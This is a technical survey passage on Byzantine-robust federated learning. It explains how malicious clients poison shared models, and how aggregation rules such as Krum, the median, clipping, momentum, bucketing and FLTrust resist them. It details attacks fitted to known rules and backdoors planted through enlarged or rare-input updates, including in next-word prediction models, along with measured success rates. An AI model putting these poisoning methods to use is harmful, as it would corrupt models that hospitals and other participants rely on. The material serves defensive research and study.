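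Xie and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, starting them after training had made some progress. With 12 Byzantine clients, the median failed when the false gradients pointed against the honest mean, and training stalled even when the false gradients were all zero. With 11, Krum failed against small reversed gradients but withstood large ones. Earlier experiments had missed both problems. Yin and colleagues had used wrong labels, which probably produced false values on both sides of the honest ones, and Blanchard and colleagues had reversed the gradient only at large scale. Few federations would face attackers in nearly half their clients, so the experiment tests the rules' stated limits more than it tests realistic conditions.

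### Attacks fitted to a known rule

An attacker who knows the server's rule can do more damage. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) considered such knowledge plausible because an operator might publish the rule to earn trust. In each round, their attacker estimates which way the model would move without an attack, then looks for updates that make the rule move it as far as possible in the opposite direction. The error formulas for the median and trimmed mean don't rule this out because they omit constants. Fang and colleagues note that errors of 100/√m and 1/√m are of the same order, though the resulting models are very different.

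Two of their datasets were medical. One has 5,000 tissue images in eight classes from patients with colorectal cancer, and the other has measurements of cell nuclei from 569 patients for diagnosing breast cancer. The attackers controlled 20 of 100 clients and saw only those clients' data. The table gives the percentage of test cases that a neural network got wrong, before and under attack.

| Rule | Handwritten digits | Colorectal tissue | Breast cancer |
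|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, no attack | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Krum | 11 → 75 | 29 → 73 | 3 → 17 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 → 14 | 17 → 69 | 2 → 14 |
| Median | 6 → 28 | 17 → 57 | 3 → 17 |

On the tissue images, the robust rules raised the error rate even without an attacker, from 9% with the plain mean to 17% with the median or trimmed mean and 29% with Krum. This is partly because Fang and colleagues gave different groups of clients different mixes of classes, which the proofs do not cover. In most of their tests, error rates rose with this heterogeneity, probably because when honest updates vary more, malicious ones can deviate further without standing out.

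The attacks became effective only when attackers controlled more than about 10% to 15% of the clients. Keeping the aggregation rule secret helped somewhat. In a test with logistic regression on the digits, an attack designed for the trimmed mean raised the trimmed mean's error rate from 12% to 25% and the median's from 13% to 20%, but left Krum's at 14%. Fang and colleagues also tried having the server test updates on its own data and reject those that made the model worse. This worked against some of the attacks, including those designed for the trimmed mean, but not against those designed for Krum.

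Shejwalkar and Houmansadr took the optimisation approach further in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), which covers both attacks and defences. Yang, Li and colleagues wrote in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) that advanced attacks had broken all of the earlier robust rules.

### Backdoors

An operator who tests the model regularly will notice if its accuracy collapses. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model behaves normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen. Proofs that training converges give little protection against backdoors, because the attacker also wants training to succeed.

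Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Their attacker wanted the shared model to classify cars with a particular feature, such as green paint or racing stripes, as birds. This took only one malicious client in one round. The client trained a model with the backdoor and enlarged its update so that the average came out close to that model. A single client can dictate the output of any fixed weighting. The shared model then misclassified almost 100% of the chosen images, with no loss of accuracy on other images. Backdoors planted early in training soon faded, but those planted near the end lasted for many rounds.

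A backdoor can make a model misclassify images that the attacker hasn't altered. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of a car's road-sign recogniser that mistakes a certain advertisement for a stop sign. Without a backdoor, an attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards to get this effect, but a backdoor would work in every car that runs the model.

The robust rule Krum made the attack easier. It adopts one client's model whole and favours models near the current one, so the attacker no longer needed to enlarge its update. The median, another robust rule, offered more protection but reduced accuracy even without an attack, from 19.3% to 16.2% on a task of predicting the next word in Reddit posts.

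Baruch and colleagues also planted backdoors with small shifts. Their trigger was a bright square in the corner of an image, and 12 of 51 clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 80.7% of images with the trigger under the trimmed mean, 84.3% under Bulyan and 95.1% under Krum, but only 7.3% under plain averaging. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell from 59.6% to between 52% and 56% under the robust rules. An operator with no baseline might accept that accuracy.

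### Clipping and noise

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, replied that simple defences go a long way. In norm clipping, the server shortens any update u that is longer than a limit M:

u becomes u / max(1, ‖u‖/M)

Norm clipping shrinks any update that exceeds a size limit without changing its direction, so no client can outweigh the others by sending a huge update. In experiments with 30 clients per round, an attacker must multiply its intended change by about 30 to replace the model, so a limit of 3 allows a change of only about 0.1 per round.

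"Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?" used handwritten digits from 3,383 people and tested an attack meant to make the model read certain writers' sevens as ones. Unlike in earlier work, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same sevens. Most honest updates had a length below 2. With one attacker in every round, limiting each update's length to 3 stopped the backdoor and had almost no effect on normal accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to each weight helped. Even without a defence, the attack worked poorly when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

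How well this works on other tasks depends on the data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tried clipping and noise on word prediction, with 1,000 clients per round. The backdoor still worked when 5% of the clients in a round were malicious, and settings strict enough to stop it greatly reduced normal accuracy. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports partial success on text. On Reddit comments, clipping left backdoor accuracy at 60% to 70% across three tasks. On tweets, clipping reduced it to about 43%, and clipping with noise reduced it to about 35%.

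Sun and colleagues gave no method for choosing the limit and warned that an attacker might find better updates within it, as later attacks did. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) altered only the numbers that represent a few rare words. The strictest clipping that left normal accuracy intact slowed the backdoor but barely reduced its final success. The image backdoor in *FTA* (2023) needs much smaller updates than earlier backdoors, so the same clipping weakened it less.

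### Why rare inputs are hard to protect

Honest clients' training counteracts a backdoor if they hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs the attacker has chosen. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) therefore chose inputs that honest clients almost never hold. CIFAR-10 contains aeroplanes but none in Southwest Airlines colours, so their attacker collected pictures of Southwest planes and labelled them as trucks.

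Comparing updates is of little use here because the honest ones contain almost no information about Southwest planes, so no majority contradicts the attacker's update. The attacker can also train normally on everything else and keep its update no longer than an honest one. Wang and colleagues ran this attack in one round out of ten, and with careful tuning it got past all the defences they tried: norm clipping, added noise, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median. An attacker who could poison data but not control the update got past clipping and the geometric median, but Krum and Multi-Krum mostly stopped this attack on images.

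The best protection in these experiments was to give honest clients more correctly labeled images of Southwest planes. This weakened the attack, although it was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the images.

Krum succeeded against poisoned data, but it also rejected honest clients whose data was unusual. In one experiment, ten honest clients held correctly labelled Southwest planes, and Krum never selected any of their updates. In another, one honest client among 90 had 588 extra pictures of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum kept the attacker out but also rejected this client, and the final model did badly on WOW planes. The children's hospital in a federation of general hospitals is in a similar position, because its data differs from that of the other participants.

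In medicine and driving, the rare cases are often the dangerous ones. If a condition appears in one scan in 10,000, a model that misses every case loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, and a test set of 1,000 scans will probably not contain any. An attacker could plant such a failure without affecting the figures operators normally check. A robust rule could also cause it without an attacker, by repeatedly rejecting updates from the one hospital that sees the condition.

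Wang and colleagues proved that checking a finished network for backdoors is NP-hard, so no known algorithm handles every case in a reasonable time. They also proved that, under a technical condition, if small changes to an input can fool a network, a correspondingly small change to its weights can plant a backdoor. Preventing backdoors altogether is therefore at least as hard as making networks immune to altered inputs, which was a major unsolved problem in 2020. These results concern the worst case, so some methods could still find most backdoors in practice.

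### Adaptive attacks and combined defences, 2024 to 2026

Newer defences combine several signals or use a client's history, and newer attacks take each of these into account. Yang and colleagues tested FLAME, which shortens long updates to the median length and then keeps the largest group that points in similar directions. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of clients malicious, an older attack reached 13% backdoor accuracy. An attack designed for FLAME reached 75%, and one that used no knowledge of the aggregation rule or of honest updates reached 50%. Normal accuracy stayed close to 71%, its level without an attack.

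Momentum, introduced to counter the small-shift attacks, was somewhat harder to defeat. Against a rule that averages the n − f momentum vectors closest together, backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 14% with 5% malicious clients but reached 67% with 10%. On images of clothing, the same defence worked with 10% malicious clients but failed with 20%.

Yang and colleagues also found that a clipping limit is hard to set. With a limit of 10, a CIFAR-10 model reached 66% accuracy without an attack but only 11% when a tenth of the clients were malicious. With a limit of 0.1, the model learned almost nothing, reaching 12% accuracy even when every client was honest.

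*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests defences against an attacker that knows the aggregation rule, its settings and all honest updates before sending its own. The table gives the smallest number of malicious clients, out of 20, that broke each defence on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Malicious clients | Backdoor success (%) | Normal accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6 | 83.0 |
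| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5 | 87.9 |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3 | 78.9 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 1 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 99.8 | 83.5 |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6 | 82.2 |
| Multi-Metrics, which combines three distance measures | 4 | 98.9 | 76.2 |

Fenaux and colleagues explain these failures by how far a malicious update deviates from the honest ones. Robust aggregation and outlier detection work against large deviations. Fine-tuning, or training the aggregated model a little further on trusted data, removes backdoors whose updates deviate only slightly. An attacker who faces only one kind of defence can choose the size of deviation it doesn't handle. FLAME combines several methods, but all of them work best against attacks that stand out, so small deviations by several clients get through.

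Their defence applies a rule such as Krum or FLAME and then fine-tunes the model, so an attacker has to deviate little enough to pass the rule but enough to survive fine-tuning. The three best combinations withstood every attack they tried, but it remains a conjecture that no deviation can do both. In 2026, *XFED* proposed an attack whose malicious clients do not need to collude, and *EnCAgg* proposed a clustering rule to defend against attacks that change over time.

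The combined defence also needs clean data from the same source as the clients' data. Fenaux and colleagues gave the server 2,000 images, slightly fewer than an average client held. Institutions in a federation could probably assemble a set of that size, but it would help less with rare cases. If a condition appears in one scan in 10,000, a random set of 2,000 scans would have about an 18% chance of including any examples.

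## 2020 to 2023: momentum, clipping, mixing and trusted data

The small-shift attacks worked because honest updates differ so much that the server can mistake a false one for an honest one. Each client computes its gradient on a small random batch, which adds noise that changes from round to round. Clients also hold different data, which makes their updates differ in the same way every round. Averaging over time reduces the noise but not the differences caused by the data, so researchers developed separate methods for the two problems. Other researchers gave the server a small dataset of its own to check each update against.

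### Why a rule needs memory

The rules of 2017 and 2018 use only the current round's updates, without regard to which client sent each one. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proved that attackers can defeat any such rule, no matter how long training runs.

For example, suppose ten clients train a single weight, and in a typical round the server receives nine values of 0 and one of 5. If all ten are honest and each draws an unusual batch with a gradient of 5 about one time in ten, the true gradient is 0.5. If client 7 is Byzantine and always sends 5, the true gradient is 0. A rule that uses only the list of values must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. This error has the same direction every round, so it accumulates. A server that records which client sent each value can soon distinguish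 the two cases, because honest 5s come from different clients across rounds.

The theorem covers every method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the clients' names in each round. This includes the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and Bulyan. If σ² is the variance of an honest gradient and μ measures how sharply the error surface curves, there is a strongly convex problem on which the final loss exceeds the best possible by an amount of order

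(f/n)·σ²/μ

The proof requires at least 4(1 + log t) Byzantine clients for t rounds. For 100 rounds that is more than 20, so the proof does not strictly cover a federation of ten hospitals. In practice, far fewer attackers are enough, as Baruch and colleagues had found with Krum.

Memory helps only if the same clients stay Byzantine. If a different group can be Byzantine in each round, as Chen, Su and Xu allowed in 2017, the lower bound applies to every algorithm. An attacker could get the same effect by rejoining under new names, so Karimireddy and colleagues propose registering participants in advance. Hospitals can do this easily, but a phone that joins only once has no history for the algorithm to use.

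### Client momentum

The simplest form of memory is client momentum. Instead of its latest gradient g, each client sends a running average m, which it updates in every round:

new m = (1 − β)·g + β·m

With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. Noise is independent between rounds, so averaging largely cancels it out, but a bias in the same direction every round remains in full. If the true gradient changes slowly, the variance of an honest client's m settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) times that of a single gradient. For β = 0.9 that is one nineteenth, so the standard deviation falls from σ to 0.23σ. An attacker who shifts every weight by σ is then more than four standard deviations from the honest mean.

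In the earlier example with 51 clients, with β = 0.9, an honest update scores about 4 and the false one about 32, so Krum no longer selects the false one. The attackers can still get their update selected by making the shift smaller, but the largest shift that works falls from about 1.26σ to 0.29σ.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum removes the permanent error if the server's rule is good enough. The rule's squared error must be at most a constant times the Byzantine share times the variance of the honest updates. Leaving out constants, the average squared length of the gradient over T rounds is then of order

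σ·√((1 + f)/(nT))

which shrinks to zero as training continues. Reaching a given accuracy takes about 1 + f times as many rounds as it would without attackers, or three times as many for f = 2.

Krum and the median do not meet this condition on their own, because they can miss the honest mean even when no client is Byzantine. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) found a weaker condition that the median and a slightly modified Krum do meet. It requires only that the rule's error be at most λ times the largest distance between two honest updates, for some fixed λ. Honest clients' momentums move closer together as training proceeds, so the error shrinks too. The proof allows any Byzantine minority and needs no unusual assumptions about the noise.

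A smaller λ means faster convergence, and no rule can have a λ below f/(n − f). The rule that averages the tightest group of n − f updates comes within a factor of two of this limit, though Blanchard and colleagues had set it aside as too slow to compute.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested four attacks on three image datasets. Momentum combined with a robust rule worked best, and either one alone did badly against some of the attacks. Momentum includes gradients from earlier versions of the model, so it lags behind the true gradient. The proof assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same source.

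### Centred clipping

Norm clipping limits the length of each update, whereas centred clipping limits how far it may lie from a reference point v, normally the previous round's result. The server

1. subtracts v from each update,
2. shortens any difference that is longer than a radius τ to length τ, and
3. averages the differences and adds the average to v.

In symbols, the result is

v + (1/n)·Σ (uᵢ − v)·min(1, τ/‖uᵢ − v‖)

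One client can move the result by at most τ/n, whatever it sends. Suppose the five updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 100, with v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5. The differences from v are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 99, and the server clips the last to 0.5. Their average is then 0.16, so the result is 1.16, compared with an honest mean of 1.075. If the fifth client sends −100 instead, the result is 0.96. Setting τ to 1,000 would clip nothing and give the plain mean of 20.86, while setting it to 0.01 would keep the result within 0.01 of v.

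Clipping works well with momentum because momentums change little from one round to the next. The previous round's aggregate is therefore usually a good reference point, and one pass of clipping is enough. The server's work grows in proportion to n, compared with n² for Krum.

The original guarantee was weak because it covered at most one Byzantine client in ten and its error bound had a constant of 4,000, which Karimireddy and colleagues had not tried to improve. Farhadkhani and colleagues objected that the server must also know the variance of the gradients to choose τ.

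Karimireddy and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them malicious, or eleven for the *Fall of Empires* attack. Momentum helped nearly every rule, and centred clipping did best in almost all tests. Against the two small-shift attacks, it came close to matching training without attackers. Accuracy also stayed high for clipping radii τ from 0.1 to 1,000, but these tests may not show how much the choice of τ matters. A radius of 1,000 probably clips nothing, and the attacks sent no very large updates, so a plain average would have survived many of them too.

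Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, tested larger outliers and found that centred clipping broke down, especially when clients' data differed strongly or many clients were Byzantine. They proved that the method tolerates any Byzantine minority if the radius is right, but that its result is biased. In the example above, repeating the clipping step with the same radius brings the result to 1.2, not 1.075, because the shortened outlier keeps shifting it in one direction.

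Their alternative gives no weight to updates outside the radius. With τ = 0.5, it settles at 1.075. On three image datasets, it beat the competing rules in most tests. But attackers can stay inside the radius. If the server starts from 1.2 and the fifth client sends 1.7, that update is right at the edge, so it still counts and the result stays at 1.2. An honest client outside the radius also loses all its influence, whereas clipping would have left it some.

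### How a median can ignore honest clients

Suppose ten honest hospitals train a model in which one weight matters only for children. In every round, seven general hospitals send 0 for this weight and three children's hospitals send 1. The mean is 0.3, but the median is 0, so the model never learns from the three children's hospitals' updates for this weight. Krum also returns 0, because the seven identical updates are one another's nearest neighbours. Momentum makes no difference, because each hospital already sends the same number every round.

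Karimireddy and colleagues first saw robust aggregation rules ignore rare classes in data that did not differ between clients. They built a version of MNIST in which each digit class was half as common as the one before, shuffled it and divided it among 16 machines, each of which computed its gradient on one example at a time. With no attacker present, Krum, the median and the geometric median reached at most about 75% accuracy, because the model learned only the two most common digits, which made up that share of the data. Larger batches fix this when all clients have similar data, because each batch contains a mixture of classes, but they do not fix it when clients' data differs, as when hospitals see different patients.

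An attacker can exploit these differences without sending anything false. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) introduced the mimic attack, in which every malicious client copies one honest client's update. No filter can distinguish the copies from the original, and the copied client's data gains weight relative to everyone else's. In the hospital example, two attackers who copy a general hospital would give its side nine votes against three.

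### Bucketing

If no single client represents the whole federation, the server can construct updates that do so better. In bucketing, the server

1. shuffles the updates at random, afresh in every round,
2. divides them into buckets of s updates and averages each bucket, and
3. applies Krum, a median or another robust rule to the averages.

Chen, Su and Xu averaged clients' updates in batches in 2017 to reduce noise. Reshuffling the clients each round groups those in a minority with different clients over time, so the aggregation rule is less likely to exclude the minority's updates in every round.

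When the ten hospitals are paired at random, the three 1s fall into different pairs two-thirds of the time. The five averages are then 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with a median of 0.5. Otherwise, two of the 1s share a pair, the averages are 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the median is 0. Over many rounds, the median averages 0.33, close to the true mean of 0.3.

One Byzantine client can corrupt the average of its whole bucket. Buckets of size s divide the variance among honest updates by s but can multiply the Byzantine share by s. The share after bucketing has to stay below a quarter for Krum and below a half for the two medians. If two of ten hospitals are attackers, grouping the hospitals in pairs gives five buckets, of which up to two are bad, which is acceptable for a median but too many for Krum. If 30% of clients are Byzantine, even buckets of two are unsafe for all three rules, because the Byzantine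 share could reach 60%.

The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits when clients hold different digits. The test without attackers had 20 clients, and some digits were much rarer than others. The mimic attack test had 25 clients, five of them malicious, and the digits were equally common.

| Rule | No attacker (%) | With pairs (%) | Mimic attack (%) | With pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
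| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing recovered most of the accuracy that the medians had lost, but Krum still performed poorly under the mimic attack. Plain averaging did well because every update was genuine. Centred clipping achieved almost the same accuracy as plain averaging, possibly because its radius was wide enough to leave most updates unchanged.

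Averaging in pairs does not help if only one or two of the ten hospitals send 1. At most two of the five averages can then differ from 0, so the median is always 0. Larger buckets would give a lone hospital some influence, but they would also give some to a lone attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this trade-off completely, because a server cannot distinguish a client with unusual data from a malicious one.

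### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Bucketing's guarantee holds on average over the random shuffles, so an unlucky shuffle can still do damage. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaced the random groups with groups of similar updates. For each of the n updates, the server

1. measures the distance to every other update,
2. finds the n − f nearest, counting the update itself, and
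3. replaces the update with their average.

The method then applies a robust rule to the n mixed updates. It needs only f < n/2. Finding the neighbours takes on the order of n²d operations for a model with d weights, the same as Krum.

With the ten hospitals and f = 2, each update becomes the average of eight. An update of 0 averages seven 0s and one 1, which gives 0.125, and an update of 1 averages three 1s and five 0s, which gives 0.375. The median is then 0.125. This is less than bucketing's long-run 0.33, but it is the same in every round. If only one or two hospitals send 1, the result is again 0, because the server is set to tolerate two Byzantine clients and cannot distinguish them from two honest hospitals that differ from all the others.

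Allouah and colleagues measured the gain with the robustness coefficient κ, the largest possible squared error of a rule's output divided by the variance of the honest updates. Mixing changes κ to at most

8f/(n − f)·(κ + 1)

When only a small share of clients is Byzantine, the new value is small even if the original rule was mediocre. With κ = 10 and f = 1, it is 0.9 for 100 clients but about 9.8 for ten, which is hardly an improvement. Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that the bound guarantees an improvement only when the Byzantine share is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth.

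The experimental results were better than this bound suggests. Four of the 17 clients were malicious, and the clients held extremely different sets of handwritten digits. Every client used momentum. The table gives each method's accuracy under the worst of five attacks. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone (%) | With bucketing (%) | With nearest-neighbour mixing (%) |
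|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Judged by the worst attack, which is a sensible test because an attacker can choose, nearest-neighbour mixing helped every rule, while bucketing made the geometric median worse. But mixing did not help against every attack. Under the small-shift attack, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. The figures also overstate the performance of all the methods, because they record the highest accuracy at any point in training, which an operator under attack could not easily identify. Even so, the best combination lost 19 percentage points on a task that is nearly solved without attackers.

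### Trusted data on the server

All these methods compare clients with one another, so they fail once most clients are Byzantine. A server with correctly labelled data of its own does not need an honest majority. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a "root dataset" of only 100 examples. In each round,

1. the server trains on the root dataset as a client would, which gives a reference update g₀,
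2. it gives each client's update a trust score, the cosine of the angle between that update and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative,
3. it rescales every update to the length of g₀, and
4. it averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Suppose the model has two weights and g₀ = (1, 0). One client sends (2, 0), which points in the same direction as g₀, so it scores 1 and is rescaled to (1, 0). Another sends (3, 4), which scores 0.6 and is rescaled to (0.6, 0.8). A third client, the attacker, sends (−100, 0), which points in the opposite direction, so it scores zero and has no effect, however large it is. The weighted average is ((1, 0) + 0.6·(0.6, 0.8))/1.6 = (0.85, 0.3).

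Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with a fifth of the clients malicious and with mixes of classes that varied between clients. The table gives the percentage of test images the model misclassified without an attack and under the worst of four attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. They designed one of the four specifically for FLTrust.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | Colorectal tissue |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 16 → 90 | 10 → 64 |
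| Krum | 54 → 90 | 24 → 95 |
| Trimmed mean | 24 → 72 | 10 → 55 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 25 → 82 | 11 → 47 |
| FLTrust | 18 → 20 | 10 → 13 |

On handwritten digits, FLTrust withstood the older attacks with up to 90% of clients malicious. It tolerated roughly 40% to 60% malicious clients, depending on the dataset, under an attack designed to defeat it. The clients' contribution still mattered, as FLTrust had an error rate of 5%, compared with 21% for a model trained only on the server's 100 digits.

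The proof covers any number of malicious clients but assumes that the root dataset and every client's data come from the same source. It also requires a strongly convex problem, and its error bound grows with √(d/r), where d is the number of model weights and r is the number of root examples. With a million weights and 100 root examples, that factor is 100, so the theorem guarantees little for large networks.

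Cao and colleagues also measured what happens when the root data is unrepresentative. A representative sample of the tissue images would contain 12.5% from each of the eight classes. When 40% of the root images came from one class, the error rate under the attack designed for FLTrust was 14%, almost the same as before. When 60% came from one class, the error rate under that attack was 89%, about as bad as guessing, although it was still only 13% without an attack. When all the root images came from one class, the error rate was 89% even without an attack.

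A moderately unbalanced root dataset is therefore adequate for common classes, but a random set of 100 scans will almost never include a rare condition. The reference update would then contain no information about that condition, and a hospital that specialises in it might get a low trust score because its updates point in a different direction. FLTrust kept backdoor success to 3% or less, but the backdoors tested used artificial triggers and greatly enlarged updates. The rare natural inputs used in *Attack of the Tails* would be a harder test.

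Instead of comparing directions, a server can test each client's model on its own data, as Fang and colleagues had tried in 2019 with mixed results. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, have the server

1. compute the loss of every client's model on its trusted data,
2. sort the losses into a low group and a high group with a standard clustering method, and
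3. average the models in the low group.

The method does not require the number of malicious clients, and one honest client is enough. In the simplest case, the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss. That loss cannot be higher than the honest clients' average, however many bad models the attackers submit. In simulations with ten clients, the method did better than Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean against wrong labels, reversed updates and random noise. These attacks were fairly weak because the malicious clients acted independently.

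The method again assumes that clients have similar data. Clustering the losses into two groups puts at least one client in the high-loss group unless all the losses are equal, so the server rejects at least one client in nearly every round, even if all ten are honest. If the server's data comes from general hospitals, the rejected client will often be the children's hospital. A backdoored model that works normally on ordinary scans would have a low loss and pass.

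### Learned aggregation weights

A server without trusted data can ask the clients to do the testing. FedLAW, which Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, learns how much weight to give each client while it trains the model. Unlike the fixed weights of FedAvg, these change in response to what clients send. In each round,

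1. the clients send their gradients,
2. the server combines them with the current weights and sends back a trial model,
3. the clients report their loss on the trial model and a new gradient,
4. the server shifts weight towards clients whose gradients lower the weighted loss, and
5. it updates the shared model with the new weights.

To prevent a few clients from dominating the aggregate, at most s clients may have a non-zero weight, and no weight may exceed a cap t. If there are ten hospitals, with s = 8 and t = 1/8, the server must drop two and weight the rest equally. A higher cap lets it favour some of the remaining hospitals, for instance to make up for a class of images that became scarce when it dropped the others.

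The guarantee requires n ≥ 2f + 2 and honest gradients that do not differ too much relative to the length of their mean. It also requires that no Byzantine gradient be longer than the longest honest one, a condition the server can approximate by clipping. A separate theorem covers clients that also report false losses. Each round needs two exchanges with every client instead of one, although Parsa and colleagues report that faster learning can make up for the extra exchange.

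The tests of FedLAW used 200 clients, up to 40% of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, with wrong labels and data that differed moderately between clients, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, the best alternative. Bulyan's guarantee requires fewer than 25% of clients to be malicious, so it did not apply here. With reversed gradients and data that differed strongly between clients, FedLAW's lead was smaller, 59.4% to 56.2%, and versions of the geometric median and centred clipping diverged. Against the small-shift attack, FedLAW did about as well as the best older methods.

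The weights usually settled within 20 rounds. Parsa and colleagues see adaptive weights as a way to represent honest clients more fairly, and in their tests the weight did go to honest clients. But the server minimises the weighted loss, and it can also do this by moving weight away from clients with hard cases. A hospital that sees mostly difficult scans will report a high loss while the model handles them badly, and a low weight gives the hospital little chance to improve the model.

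## 2021 to 2026: measuring robustness and proving its limits

The proofs behind these rules are hard to compare because they bound different quantities. Krum's proof limits an angle, the proofs for the median and trimmed mean limit the distance to the best weights, and Farhadkhani and colleagues' λ limits the error relative to the distance between the two most different honest updates. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues proposed a single measure, the robustness coefficient κ, and much of the later theory uses it. With it, researchers could compare rules and prove how well the best possible rule could do.

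### One number for each rule

Take any group S of n − f updates. Let x̄ be the group's mean and V its variance, the average squared distance of its members from x̄. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ·V

for every list of n updates and every such group. The server does not know which n − f clients are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every group that could be the honest one.

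This condition is demanding even for the five updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 100, whose median is 1.1. If the 100 is false, the mean of the honest updates is 1.075, their variance is 0.022, and the median's squared error is only 0.03 times that variance. But if the 0.9 is false and the 100 comes from an honest client with unusual data, the honest mean is 25.85, the variance is 1,833, and the median's squared error is 613, about a third of the variance.

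A rule that satisfies the inequality with κ = 2 also satisfies it with κ = 3, so a rule has no single κ, and comparisons have relied on whatever value somebody managed to prove. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, removed the ambiguity by defining the optimal coefficient κ* as the smallest value that works:

κ*(F) = the largest value of ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² / V over all lists and all groups S

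One bad list is enough to prove a lower bound on κ*. An upper bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every possible list, and the known upper bounds may be far too high.

### How κ limits training

Suppose each honest client computes its gradient on all its data, and the variance of the honest gradients never exceeds G², whatever the current weights. Let L measure how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move. Allouah and colleagues proved that after T rounds with step size 1/L, the server can pick a model at which the gradient g of the honest clients' average loss satisfies

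‖g‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L·(starting loss − lowest possible loss)/T

The second term shrinks as training continues, but the first, 4κG², does not. κ depends on the aggregation rule, and G depends on how much the clients' data differs. If all clients hold the same data, G is zero, and training with any rule that has a finite κ eventually reaches a point where the gradient is zero. When clients train on random batches and send momentum, the result is similar, but the first term becomes 36κG².

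### The limit for every rule

Suppose ten hospitals train one weight with f = 2, and eight send 0 while two send 1. If the eight that sent 0 are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so the definition allows no error and the rule must return 0. But the honest hospitals could instead be the two that sent 1 and six of those that sent 0. Their updates would then have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The server receives the same list in both cases, so the rule still returns 0. Its squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance, so κ must be at least 1/3.

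The argument works for any n and f. With n − f zeros and f ones, the possible honest mean is f/(n − f) and the variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared mean by the variance gives

κ ≥ f/(n − 2f)

If half the clients send 0 and half send 1, either half may be the honest one. The rule would have to return 0 in one case and 1 in the other from the same inputs, so no finite κ exists and every rule fails once half the clients are Byzantine. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) tabulates the bound on κ below that point, where it rises steeply from 0.33 with 20% Byzantine clients to 0.75 with 30% and 2 with 40%.

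### Choosing a rule for ten clients

The table gives the known limits on κ* for n = 10 and f = 2.

| Rule | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging m = 8 updates | 1.33 | 4.43 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 | 7.11 |
| Geometric median | 1 | 7.11 |
| Krum | 1 | 7.77 |

Allouah and colleagues proved the upper bounds for the trimmed mean and the two medians, and Bareilles and colleagues proved those for Krum and Multi-Krum. The Multi-Krum bound is the first proof that the rule is robust, and it came nine years after Blanchard and colleagues introduced the rule. Both papers analyse a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour than the original.

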